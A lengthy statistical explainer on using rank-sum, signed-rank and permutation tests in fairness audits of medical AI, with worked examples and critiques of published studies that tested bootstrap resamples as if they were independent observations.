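Suppose a model outlines tumours on scans, and the auditor scores each outline by its overlap with a radiologist's outline, from 0 to 1. There are five patients in group A and five in group B, and the auditor decided beforehand to test whether overlap is lower in group B. The first step is to pool the ten values and rank them from lowest to highest:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
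|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Group | B | B | B | A | B | A | B | A | A | A |

The ranks of group B add up to 18 and those of group A to 37. Subtracting the lowest sum that five patients can have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, gives the statistic $U$:

$$U_A = R_A - \frac{n_A(n_A+1)}{2} = 37 - 15 = 22, \qquad U_B = 18 - 15 = 3$$

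If group membership has nothing to do with overlap, all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten ranks to group B are equally likely. One has a rank sum of 15, one has 16, two have 17 and three have 18, so seven have a rank sum at or below the observed 18. The exact one-tailed p-value is 7/252, or 0.028. A two-tailed test also counts the seven arrangements in which group A's rank sum is 18 or lower, which gives 0.056.

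For larger groups, software uses a normal approximation:

$$z = \frac{U_A - n_A n_B/2}{\sqrt{n_A n_B (n_A+n_B+1)/12}} = \frac{22 - 12.5}{4.79} = 1.98$$

This corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of 0.024. Because $U$ takes only whole values when there are no ties, many programs first move it half a unit towards its mean, which gives a p-value of 0.030.

Tied patients each receive the average of their ranks. The standard tables of exact p-values assume that all values differ, so they are no longer exact when there are ties. In an example with eight values per group and several ties, nbviewer's *resampling tutorial 2a* obtained a p-value of 0.0148 from the "exact" option of SciPy's rank-sum function and 0.0135 by enumerating all 12,870 arrangements. A few ties have little effect, but data that record only a hit or a miss for each patient consist almost entirely of ties.

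### The smallest possible p-value

The most extreme result is that every patient in group B scores below every patient in group A. Only one arrangement does this, so the exact one-tailed p-value can never be lower than

$$p_{\min} = 1 \Big/ \binom{n_A+n_B}{n_B}$$

| Group sizes | Arrangements | Smallest one-tailed p | Smallest two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
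| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1 and 240 | 241 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With three patients in each group, the p-value cannot be below 0.05. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* states that a p-value below 0.05 is impossible with seven or fewer patients in total, but this is true only for two-tailed tests.

The last row compares one patient with a majority group of 240. If that patient scores below all 240, the p-value is 0.004. The test is still valid, since this would happen by chance in only one of 241 audits, but a single wrong label or corrupted scan could produce the same result.

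Because the p-value can take only certain values, the false positive rate is usually below the nominal 5%. McGill University's *Math204 Randomization* lists the 120 arrangements for groups of three and seven. A two-tailed test at 0.05 can reject only at the two lowest and two highest rank sums, which together make up 3.3% of the arrangements.

### U as a probability

$U$ also has a direct meaning. The rank of a patient in group A is the number of group A patients up to and including that patient, plus the number of group B patients below. Over the whole of group A, the first part always adds up to 15. Subtracting 15 therefore leaves the number of pairs, one patient from each group, in which the group A patient has the higher value. That happens in 22 of the 25 pairs here, and dividing gives a proportion:

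$$\hat\theta = \frac{U_A}{n_A n_B} = \frac{22}{25} = 0.88$$

The rank-sum statistic U, divided by the number of pairs with one patient from each group, estimates the probability that a random patient from group A has a higher value than a random patient from group B, with ties counted as half. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals*, call this probability the Mann-Whitney effect. AUROC is the same quantity when the groups are cases and non-cases and the values are risk scores. Newcombe's interval for AUROC therefore applies to the comparison of overlaps here, where it runs from 0.50 to 0.98.

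An audit should report this probability and the difference in the original units alongside the p-value. If the worst overlap in group B had been 0.10 instead of 0.52, the gap in means would have grown from 0.14 to 0.22, but the ranks, $U$ and the p-value would not have changed. This makes the test robust to outliers, but in a fairness audit the outliers may be the patients whom the model failed most badly.

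### Which audit data suit the test

The rank-sum test needs one value per patient, and the values must have a meaningful order. Segmentation overlap, the absolute error of a predicted measurement, and warning time (the hours between an alarm and the onset of sepsis) all qualify. A patient for whom no alarm sounded has no warning time to average, but the auditor can still give that patient the lowest rank.

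The rank-sum test also suits ordered grades, such as clinicians' ratings of AI-written reports. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, gives an invented trial with four grades of improvement and 10,000 patients in each arm. A t-test, which compares means, gave a p-value above 0.999 when the grades were coded 1 to 4, and 0.005 when the lowest grade was coded 0 instead of 1. The rank-sum test gave the same result both times because the order of the grades did not change.

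Each value must come from a different patient, so if a patient has several images, the auditor should first average that patient's values. Values computed on bootstrap resamples don't meet this requirement.

On hit-or-miss data, the test is roughly a test of two proportions. In the invented audit, most of the 4,800 pairs are ties, and the estimated probability is 0.575, one half plus half of the gap. The normal approximation, corrected for ties, gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.08, the same as the pooled test of proportions, and a one-tailed p-value of 0.04. But the approximation is poor here. Counting all the ways to choose 20 of the 260 patients gives an exact one-tailed p-value of 0.08. An auditor who relied on the default output would therefore report a significant gap that the exact calculation doesn't support.

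Raw risk scores are the least suitable input. Suppose a model ranks every case above every non-case in both groups, but 30% of one group has the disease and 10% of the other. Scores will then be higher in the first group. With 200 patients in each group, the one-tailed p-value would typically be about 0.0003, even though the model makes no ranking errors. The test can also miss a real gap, because two groups can have identical score distributions when the scores are informative in only one of them. Comparing the scores of cases only is more useful, because if sick patients in one group tend to get lower scores than sick patients in another, a common threshold is likely to miss more of them.

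### Paired data and the signed-rank test

The signed-rank test, which Wilcoxon also introduced, is the right test for paired data, such as a language model's answers to the same clinical case with two different patient descriptions. It takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones.

Suppose a model gives five cases probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 for needing urgent care. After the auditor adds a demographic description, the probabilities are 0.08, 0.27, 0.46, 0.65 and 0.84. If each probability were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall with probability 1/2⁵ = 1/32, so a one-tailed paired test gives a p-value of 0.031. A one-tailed rank-sum test on the same ten numbers gives 0.35, because the differences between cases are much larger than the effect of the description.

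The names of these tests are easy to confuse. According to a statistics text from the BMJ, Wilcoxon, Mann and Whitney all described rank-sum tests, but by convention the paired test is now named after Wilcoxon and the unpaired one after Mann and Whitney. SciPy's `wilcoxon` function performs the paired test.

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) uses the signed-rank test to audit language models on emergency triage and opioid prescribing. Each hospital case has 13 versions, one without demographic details and 12 with different combinations of race and gender. The main measure of favouritism starts with a Friedman test, which checks for any difference among the paired versions. If it is significant, signed-rank tests compare each demographic version with the neutral one and with the average of the other demographic versions. The effect size is the share of cases whose probability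 rose minus the share whose probability fell, and the fairness score is 1 minus the average of the significant effects.

The medical model BioMistral had the lowest score for triage, 0.27, which Adappanavar and colleagues describe as "catastrophic allocational harm". The score shows that the descriptions moved the model's probabilities consistently in one direction, but not how far. If a description lowered all 1,020 probabilities by 0.001, the effect size would take its most extreme value and the test would be highly significant, yet hardly any triage decision would change. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, which the study scores separately. Half the triage cases were urgent, and BioMistral was right in only 51% of them all, so its probabilities were of little clinical use whatever the description.

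### Why it is not a test of medians or means

The counting argument in the example assumed that all arrangements are equally likely when there is no gap, which is true if the values have the same distribution in both groups. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, point out that one p-value can belong to several sets of hypotheses and assumptions. Karch distinguishes three hypotheses for the rank-sum test: that the distributions are identical, that the medians are equal, and that neither group tends to have higher values ($\theta = 0.5$). The test is valid for the first if the observations are independent. For the other two, the auditor must also assume that the distributions don't differ in any other way when the hypothesis is true.

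Textbooks often skip this condition, and the dental research guide introduces the test as a comparison of medians. Karch simulated two populations with the same median, 0.5, but different shapes. The share of significant results rose towards 100% as the samples grew. The test was detecting that a value from the second population exceeds one from the first with probability 0.56, rather than a difference in medians. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* presents further counterexamples and recommends reporting this probability instead. According to *Analyzing lognormal data*, the test compares medians only if the distributions have identical shapes, which lognormal distributions with different medians don't. Absolute errors are often skewed in a similar way.

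The test can also favor the group with the lower mean. Suppose overlap is close to 0.85 for all ten patients in the majority group. In the small group, which also has ten patients, it is about 0.90 for seven and 0.20 for three. The small group's mean is much lower, 0.69, but its patients have the higher value in 70% of pairs. A one-tailed test for worse performance in the small group gives a p-value above 0.9, even though the model failed on three of that group's patients. If rare, severe failures are the main concern, the auditor should count them directly.

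### Unequal spread

A model trained on few patients from a group may perform more erratically on that group without performing worse on average. This difference in spread distorts the error rate of the rank-sum test. In large samples, the variance of the estimated probability is approximately $\sigma_A^2/n_A + \sigma_B^2/n_B$, as in DeLong's method for AUROC. Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of the share of group B that lies below a random value from group A, and $\sigma_B^2$ is the same with the groups swapped. Both variances are 1/12 (about 0.083) if the two distributions are identical, and the test uses this value regardless of the data. For two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the true variances are 0.032 for the narrow group and 0.148 for the wide one.

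The damage depends on which group is small. With 240 patients in the majority and 20 in the small group, a one-tailed test at 0.05 has a false positive rate of about 10% if the small group has the wider spread, and about 1% if it has the narrower one. More data don't help as long as the ratio of group sizes stays the same. In Karch's simulations, with one group twice as large as the other, the rate for a two-tailed test stayed near 9% from the smallest samples to the largest. (The formula reproduces this figure when the smaller group has the wider spread. Karch describes the groups the other way round, which would give about 3%.)

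Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, showed that the problem affects tests based on shuffling in general, including those for means and medians. Their companion paper, *Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* (2016), covers the rank-sum test and gives examples of its misuse in economics journals. A survey, *Randomization Inference* (2024), explains that an auditor also can't safely conclude from a significant result that $\theta$ is above or below 0.5, because the test controls errors only when the two distributions are identical.

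The Brunner-Munzel test addresses this by estimating a separate variance for each group, and Karch recommends it as the default. Schüürhuis and colleagues warn that it rejects the null hypothesis too often in small samples, particularly at strict significance levels such as 0.01, and they propose a corrected version. Studentized permutation tests are another remedy.

Sometimes the auditor can avoid the problem by testing a different value. Suppose the values in the normal example are signed errors, and the model over- and underestimates equally often in both groups. Neither group then tends to have higher values, so a significant rank-sum result would be a false positive. With absolute errors, the patient from the wide group has the larger error in 70% of pairs. Taking absolute values turns the difference in spread into a difference in error size, which is closer to what matters to patients.

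### One tail or two

A one-tailed test puts the entire 5% in one direction, so $z$ has to exceed 1.645 instead of 1.96. In the invented audit, this raises the power from 0.30 to 0.41 for a true gap of 0.15. A one-tailed test also needs about 21% fewer patients than a two-tailed test to reach 80% power. This is a real advantage when a subgroup has 20 cases and no more are available.

The argument for using a one-tailed test is that many auditors want to detect a difference in one direction, such as whether a model misses more cancers in a group that was rare in its training data. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* gives the similar example of drug side effects, where nobody needs to test whether the drug causes fewer of them than a placebo. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* justifies a one-tailed test on biological grounds, since a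 higher radiation dose should not make harm less likely.

Other statisticians set a stricter condition for using a one-tailed test. In a 1994 BMJ note quoted in the encyclopedia article *Null hypothesis*, Martin Bland and Douglas Altman wrote, "Expectation of a difference in a particular direction is not adequate justification." They accept a one-tailed test when a large difference in the other direction would lead to the same action as no difference. *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* sets a similar condition.

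Most fairness audits do not meet this condition. If a model turned out to be much less sensitive in men than in women, an auditor who had expected the reverse could not reasonably report "no difference". A large gap in favour of the small group might also be a sign of faulty labels. The condition is easier to meet when the audit has one narrow purpose, such as deciding whether a hospital should withhold a model from a group for whom earlier versions worked badly. The hospital would then deploy the model whether it worked equally well or better for that group.

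Choosing the direction after seeing the data doubles the false positive rate, which was one reason to doubt the result of the intensive care audit. Cox (1982), in *Statistical significance tests*, shows that the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can decide whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. If 60 of 100 patients prefer one drug to another, the one-sided p-value is 0.029 and the two-sided one is 0.057. Cox regards the choice as largely a matter of convention and advises readers to check which version a paper used. *The Search for Significance* objects more strongly, because nobody can verify when the researchers made the choice and they may switch to a one-sided test to reach significance. Unless a dated audit plan names the direction, a reader should double the reported p-value, which in the tumour example turns 0.028 into 0.056.

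### Ranking patients across groups

Since AUROC is $U$ divided by the number of pairs, an auditor can change its meaning by changing which pairs to count. The usual subgroup AUROC compares cases with non-cases from the same group. But a hospital that applies one threshold to everybody, or works through one waiting list, also ranks patients from different groups against each other. In 2019 Kallus and Zhou introduced the cross-group AUROC, or xAUC, for this purpose. For risk scores $R$, it is

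$$\text{xAUC}(m,n) = P(R_i > R_j \mid i \text{ is a case in group } m,\; j \text{ is a non-case in group } n)$$

Suppose group A has two cases, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and two non-cases, with scores of 0.5 and 0.3. Group B has two cases, with scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and two non-cases, with scores of 0.10 and 0.05. The AUROC within each group is 1. Group A's cases outrank all of group B's non-cases, so xAUC(A, B) is 1. But group B's cases outrank group A's non-cases in only one of four pairs, so xAUC(B, A) is 0.25. In the other three pairs, a shared waiting list ordered by score would put a healthy patient from group A ahead of a sick patient from group B.

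With $k$ groups there are $k^2$ such values. Wang, Hong and colleagues propose one value per group, the gAUC, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026). It counts every pair of a case and a non-case in which at least one patient belongs to the group. They applied it to PREVENT, an equation that predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, in 166,088 US patients, of whom 2,934 had an event.

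| Group | AUROC within group | gAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 |

The within-group values hardly differ by race or ethnicity, while the gAUC is clearly lower for Hispanic and Asian patients. Chance is unlikely to explain the lower gAUC. If Asian patients had events at the average rate, about 280 of them were cases, enough for a standard error of roughly 0.02. Wang and colleagues caution that the measure is very uncertain for small groups, even in a large study.

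It is much less clear which groups are worse off. Wang and colleagues also analysed the time until each event, using a measure of whether patients with earlier events had higher scores. On this measure, Hispanic patients had a higher group-level value than others (0.841 against 0.775), Asian patients had a higher value than Black or White patients, and patients with public insurance had a lower value than those with private insurance (0.630 against 0.816). All these differences are in the opposite direction to those in the gAUC. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical" and do not address the reversal in their discussion.

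The gAUC is also limited because it counts each cross-group pair towards both groups. In the example with eight patients, it is 0.75 for both group A and group B, although only group B's cases rank too low. The xAUC measures the two directions separately, so it is the better choice when an audit covers only a few groups.

Neither measure separates unfair scores from real differences in risk. Publicly insured patients in the US include most people over 65, and a sound model will rank many healthy 75-year-olds above 45-year-olds who later have a heart attack. A cross-group gap is therefore a reason to check calibration in each group, which can show whether one group's scores are too low or its risk is actually lower.

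## Rank-sum tests applied to bootstrap resamples

The rank-sum test compares two lists of values, but an audit of sensitivity or AUROC produces only one value per group. Some researchers generate more values by bootstrapping. They might draw 100 resamples, compute the measure for both groups on each one, and use a rank-sum test to compare the two sets of 100 values. The test treats each value as a new observation, although they all come from the same patients, so the p-value can be extremely small even when the data contain little evidence of a gap.

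### Two audits of intensive care alarms

*FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source tool that uses this procedure to audit early-warning systems, which repeatedly score a patient and sound an alarm when a problem such as organ failure looks likely. The tool compares each patient group with all other patients. It draws 100 resamples of the test patients and computes measures such as sensitivity, precision and AUROC for both groups. It then applies the Mann-Whitney U test to the two sets of values, with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The size of the gap is the difference between the two sets' medians.

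The audit report stars each group that is significantly worse off and, for each measure, lists the three starred groups with the largest gaps. The tool applies the same test to other questions, such as whether alarms come later for some groups and whether blood pressure or lactate levels differ between groups. Hoche and colleagues write that they "enforced best statistical practices". In their comparison of seven fairness tools, only theirs and AI Fairness 360 get a tick for robust statistical analysis.

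Three of the FAMEWS researchers also worked on a system that predicts respiratory failure and failed extubation (a patient needing the breathing tube again within 48 hours). Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *RMS*. Their fairness analysis has the same design, with 100 resamples of the 4,401 test patients, a Mann-Whitney test and a Bonferroni correction. However, it uses a stricter significance level of 0.1%. They used bootstrapping because some groups had few patients.

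The groups are small for some of the measures. If the test set has a proportional share of the dataset's failed extubations, it contains about 210. Trauma patients make up about 5% of the dataset, so they may account for only about ten of these. For trauma patients, precision at a threshold that catches 20% of failures would then depend on about two detected failures.

Hüser and colleagues state that they assumed the two groups' samples were independent, which is reasonable because the groups share no patients. But the test also requires the values within each group to be separate observations from the population, and 100 resamples of the same trauma patients don't meet that requirement.

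### How the number of resamples sets the p-value

Once the test patients are fixed, the resamples are independent draws from the observed data rather than from the population. Each group's resampled sensitivities scatter around that group's observed sensitivity. A rank-sum test on them therefore compares the two observed sensitivities, and the auditor already knows whether those differ. With enough resamples, the result is always significant unless the two are equal.

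The formula for the test shows how fast this happens. Suppose the auditor draws $B$ resamples per group. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a resampled value from the majority exceeds one from the small group, with ties counted as half. The statistic $U$ counts the pairs in which the majority's value is higher, so it is about $\theta B^2$. If the two lists had the same distribution, $U$ would average $B^2/2$ with a variance of $B^2(2B+1)/12$. Subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation gives

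$$z = \frac{\theta B^2 - B^2/2}{\sqrt{B^2(2B+1)/12}} = (\theta - 0.5)\sqrt{\frac{12B^2}{2B+1}} \approx (\theta - 0.5)\sqrt{6B}$$

The value of $\theta$ depends on the patient data, but the auditor chooses the number of resamples, $B$. Multiplying $B$ by 100 multiplies $z$ by about ten, without any new patient data.

In the invented audit, $\theta$ is 0.927, and the observed gap is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The rank-sum test nevertheless gives these results:

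| Resamples per group | $z$ | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about $10^{-25}$ |
| 1,000 | 33 | below $10^{-230}$ |
| 10,000 | 105 | below $10^{-2000}$ |

The last p-value is too small for the usual number format, so most software would print it as zero. A valid one-tailed p-value for the same data is between about 0.04 and 0.08, depending on the method.

### False positives when there is no gap

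The same formula shows how often the procedure finds a gap where the population has none. Let $d$ be the observed gap and $s$ its standard error. The resampled gaps scatter around $d$ with roughly the same standard error, so $\theta$ is about $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If there is no true gap, $d/s$ follows a standard normal distribution. This makes $\theta$ about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so chance alone produces values near 0.9 about as often as values near 0.5.

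A one-tailed test is significant when $z$ exceeds a critical value $z_\alpha$, which is 1.645 at the 0.05 level and 3.09 at the 0.001 level. Since $\theta$ is uniform, the false positive rate is

$$0.5 - z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2B+1}{12B^2}}$$

For 100 resamples, the square root is 1/24.4. The rate is 0.5 − 1.645/24.4 = 0.43 at the 0.05 level and 0.5 − 3.09/24.4 = 0.37 at the 0.001 level.

| Resamples per group | False positives at 0.05 | False positives at 0.001 |
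|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 49% |

As the number of resamples $B$ grows, the one-tailed test's false positive rate approaches 50%, because the test is significant whenever the group happens to have the lower observed value. A two-tailed test is worse. With 100 resamples, its false positive rate is 84% at a threshold of 0.05 and 73% at 0.001, and both rates approach 100% as $B$ grows.

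The number of patients does not appear in the formula. A larger test set shrinks chance gaps and the scatter of the resamples by the same factor, so $\theta$ stays uniform. The calculation assumes that sampling variation is normal, and with only 20 cases the rates can differ from the calculated ones by several percentage points.

A Bonferroni correction barely helps, because it changes only $z_\alpha$, which grows very slowly as the significance level falls. For ten tests at an overall level of 0.05, each test is run at the 0.005 level, but its false positive rate with 100 resamples is still 39%. If ten independent comparisons had no true gap, at least one would be significant 99% of the time, although the correction is meant to keep this below 5%. If the 0.1% level of Hüser and colleagues were divided among ten tests, the false positive rate per test would still be 35%.

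The auditor would have to require a p-value below $2 \times 10^{-28}$ to bring the rate down to 5% with 100 resamples. A Bonferroni correction would be that strict only for about $10^{26}$ tests. With 1,000 resamples, the threshold would have to be about $10^{-266}$, so no fixed significance level can repair the method.

The problem is clearest in very small groups. FAMEWS lets the user exclude groups with few affected patients, but the default minimum is one. Suppose a group has a single patient with an event, and the model missed it. About 63 of 100 resamples include this patient, and the group's sensitivity is zero in all of them. If the resampled sensitivity of the other patients stays near 0.85, a rank-sum test on the resamples where sensitivity is defined gives a p-value below $10^{-26}$, although a model with 85% sensitivity in both groups would miss that patient 15% of the time.

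The list of the three largest gaps makes this worse because small groups have the noisiest estimates and therefore the largest chance gaps, and the significance filter removes few of them. A developer who uses the list to set priorities may spend time trying to fix gaps that are only noise.

### Chest X-ray studies with p-values below $10^{-90}$

Published p-values can suggest that researchers applied a rank-sum test to bootstrap resamples even when the researchers do not say so. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked how a developer should choose a model that will also be fair at other hospitals. For each of 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and patient attribute, they measured how much the chosen model's fairness gap exceeded the smallest gap among the available models.

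Picking the model whose internal features encode the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller fairness gaps on data from elsewhere, on average, than picking the model with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. The one-tailed rank-sum p-value for this difference was $9.60 \times 10^{-94}$.

A rank-sum test of 42 values against 42 cannot give an exact p-value below about $6 \times 10^{-25}$, even if every value under one rule is lower than every value under the other. The smallest p-value that Yang and colleagues report, $1.86 \times 10^{-117}$, requires at least 197 values per group. They do not state in the methods section which values they tested, but in the figure caption they mention 1,000 bootstrap samples that define the distribution of the measure. They most likely tested 1,000 resampled averages against another 1,000, although this is an inference from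 the numbers and they do not report it.

The same question applies to a second paper with the same first author, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared an X-ray model called CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images. For the model and each radiologist, they computed the difference in the share of missed cases between two patient groups, and averaged the radiologists' results. For one finding, an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest), the rank-sum test gave p-values as low as $1.58 \times 10^{-206}$.

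The 2025 paper doesn't state the test's input either. The model has only one fairness gap per finding and attribute, and the test needed more values than that. The input was probably the 1,000 bootstrap samples of the fairness gaps that the paper uses for confidence intervals.

If both papers compared 1,000 resamples with 1,000, the formula for $z$ can be solved for $\theta$:

| Comparison | Published p-value | Implied $\theta$ | $1-\theta$ |
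|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: least demographic information (accuracy) v smallest fairness gap | $9.60 \times 10^{-94}$ | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2024: least demographic information (AUROC) v smallest fairness gap | $1.95 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 2024: training that removes demographic information v ordinary training | $1.86 \times 10^{-117}$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2025: model v radiologists, gap by sex | $1.28 \times 10^{-131}$ | 0.81 | 0.19 |
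| 2025: model v radiologists, gap by age | $2.51 \times 10^{-103}$ | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 2025: model v radiologists, gap by race | $8.79 \times 10^{-93}$ | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2025: model v radiologists, gap by sex and race | $1.58 \times 10^{-206}$ | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The last column is the share of resample pairs in which the order is reversed. For two separate groups of patients, this share would be close to a one-sided bootstrap p-value, and none of these values would be significant at 0.05.

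The evidence could be stronger than this column suggests, because the rank-sum test ignores the pairing in both studies. One study compares the two selection rules on the same 42 combinations, and the other compares the model and the radiologists on the same images. The reported orderings may therefore be right. For the selection rules, a signed-rank test on the 42 differences would be a better start, although the combinations are not independent because they come from only five external datasets. Most of the 2024 paper's other findings, such as the poor transfer of fairness between hospitals, don't depend on this test.

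The 2025 results also warrant more caution because the smallest p-value comes from the comparison of White men with Black women, which probably has the fewest patients. Black women account for 2.6% of the images in the full dataset. At that rate, they would account for about 17 of the 666, and only those with the finding count towards the share of missed cases.

The confidence intervals in that paper also look too narrow. For "multiple nodules", a finding with 102 images in another dataset, Yang and colleagues report a gap between the sexes of 24.1 percentage points, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0. The standard error of the gap is smallest when the model misses no cases in one sex and nearly all the images come from the other. Even then, the simple interval would extend about 8 points in each direction. If the resamples behind the rank-sum tests also vary too little, the values of $1-\theta$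 in the table are too low.

### T-tests and binomial tests on resamples

A t-test on resampled values has the same fault. It divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of resamples, so

$$t \approx \frac{d}{s}\sqrt{B}$$

For the invented audit, $t$ is 14 with 100 resamples and 45 with 1,000. The valid calculation divides the observed gap by the standard deviation of the resampled gaps, which estimates $s$ and does not shrink as $B$ grows. The two calculations differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{B}$, but a short methods section may not show which one the researchers used.

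*Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes its test only as "the t-test with bootstrap sampling". Its method for choosing fairer models reduced measures of bias by 54% to 58% in a US emergency department and by 18% to 22% in one in Singapore, with p-values below 0.001. The datasets are large and the improvements may well be real, but the p-values are hard to interpret without knowing which values the test compared. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* likewise describes 250 bootstrap samples of AUROC followed by a paired t-test, and *Drop the shortcuts* combines 1,000 bootstrap iterations with Student's t-test.

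*Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model* (2025) contains both the valid calculation and the faulty one. Liang, Chao and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to compare a large group with a small one. They tested two models that detect cardiovascular disease on lung CT scans, using 371 exams from Black patients and more than 12,000 from White patients. They drew 10,000 samples of 371 exams from the White patients and checked how far the accuracy for Black patients was from the average accuracy across these samples.

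For one model, the average was 0.851 with a standard deviation of 0.018, and the accuracy for Black patients was 0.825. This gives a p-value of 0.076, which more resamples would not lower. The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats exams as independent, although each person in the dataset had about four.

For groups of similar size, however, Liang and colleagues recommend resampling both groups and running a "difference test" on the two sets of results. They seem to have used such a test in their first comparison, which reports average bootstrap results with p-values below 0.05 for every measure. One of these measures is precision, for which the published counts are 1,422 of 2,460 flagged exams in White patients and 71 of 119 in Black patients. These proportions, 0.58 and 0.60, are only 0.4 standard errors apart, and an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.7. (The paper lists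 these two figures as recall, having swapped the labels for precision and recall.)

For ROC curves, they compare the curve for Black patients with the curve from each resample of White patients, then use a binomial test, with each resample as a trial, to check whether more than 20% of the comparisons are significant. One model had 2,414 significant results, apparently out of 10,000, and a p-value of $2.8 \times 10^{-24}$. The same share would give a p-value of about 0.2 with 100 resamples and 0.001 with 1,000. The model's AUROC gap was 0.023, less than one standard error for a group with 84 positive exams.

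Liang and colleagues also ran the comparison with small groups drawn only from White patients, so that no racial gap was possible. Some of these groups still produced a very high number of significant results. The researchers suggest that these groups contained unusually hard cases. Random variation between small samples would produce the same pattern, and a fairness test has to allow for that variation.

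Researchers can also create extra values by retraining a model on new random splits of the data. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* describes repeating the whole procedure 30 times "to have enough samples for statistical testing", then applying a Mann-Whitney test. This is less of a problem than testing bootstrap resamples, because retraining adds real variation between models. But any two random test sets containing 25% of the data share about a quarter of their patients, and the training sets overlap even more. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) likewise describes the usual interval from cross-validation as only descriptive, because the training sets overlap.

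### What the same resamples can show

A defender of the procedure could say that a star in an audit report only marks which groups to look at, and that readers need not take the p-value literally. Hüser and colleagues also used the resamples to display variability within each group, which is a legitimate use. As a screen, with 100 resamples and a significance level of 0.001, the test would flag a true gap of 1.43 standard errors about 87% of the time, compared with 41% for a valid one-tailed test at 0.05.

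This is the best case for the method, but the flag means much less than readers will assume. With 100 resamples and a rank-sum threshold of 0.001, a group is flagged when $\theta$ exceeds 0.63, which requires an observed gap of only about a third of a standard error. With 1,000 resamples, a tenth of a standard error is enough. An auditor who wants such a sensitive screen can instead flag every group for which fewer than 37% of resampled gaps are at or below zero. This gives nearly the same flags as the rank-sum test with 100 resamples, and readers can see from the threshold that more than a third of groups without a true gap will be flagged.

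For a formal result, the auditor can subtract one group's value from the other's within each resample, then report either the percentile interval of these gaps or the share of them at or below zero (0.076 in the invented audit). FAMEWS already computes both groups' values on the same resample, so this change would need very little code.

That share is only an approximate p-value, and the usual correction is to recentre the resampled gaps. *Bootstrapping not under the null?* (2025) derives similar corrections for tests of independence, regression slopes and goodness of fit, and shows that the right correction depends on how the researcher draws the resamples.

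One hundred resamples are too few for this calculation. If the auditor counts the observed data as one more resample, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so no result could reach the 0.1% level. Reaching that level with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests would require at least 9,999 resamples. Groups with only a few cases still need the exact or Newcombe intervals.

FAMEWS uses a sounder method to check whether a model relies on different clinical variables in different groups. It forms 100 random groupings of patients and records how much the rankings of those variables differ by chance. The performance comparison needs the same kind of reference, the range of gaps that would arise if group membership were unrelated to the model's errors.

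## Permutation and other two-group tests of a gap

A permutation test provides this reference. The auditor randomly reassigns the same group labels many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. If group membership is unrelated to the model's errors, this should happen fairly often.

### Shuffling the labels

For a gap in sensitivity, the test has five steps:

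1. Keep only the patients with the condition, and compute the observed gap $d$.
2. Shuffle the group labels among these patients. Each group keeps its size but receives a random set of patients, and each patient keeps the same prediction.
3. Recompute the gap, $d^\pi$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, for example 10,000.
5. Compute the share of gaps at least as large as the observed one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{d^\pi \ge d\}}{B+1}$$

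The added 1 counts the observed labelling, which is one of the possible shuffles. If the labels are arbitrary, the observed gap is equally likely to be anywhere in the sorted list of $B+1$ gaps, so it is in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. As *Randomization Inference* explains, this argument works for any measure and any sample size.

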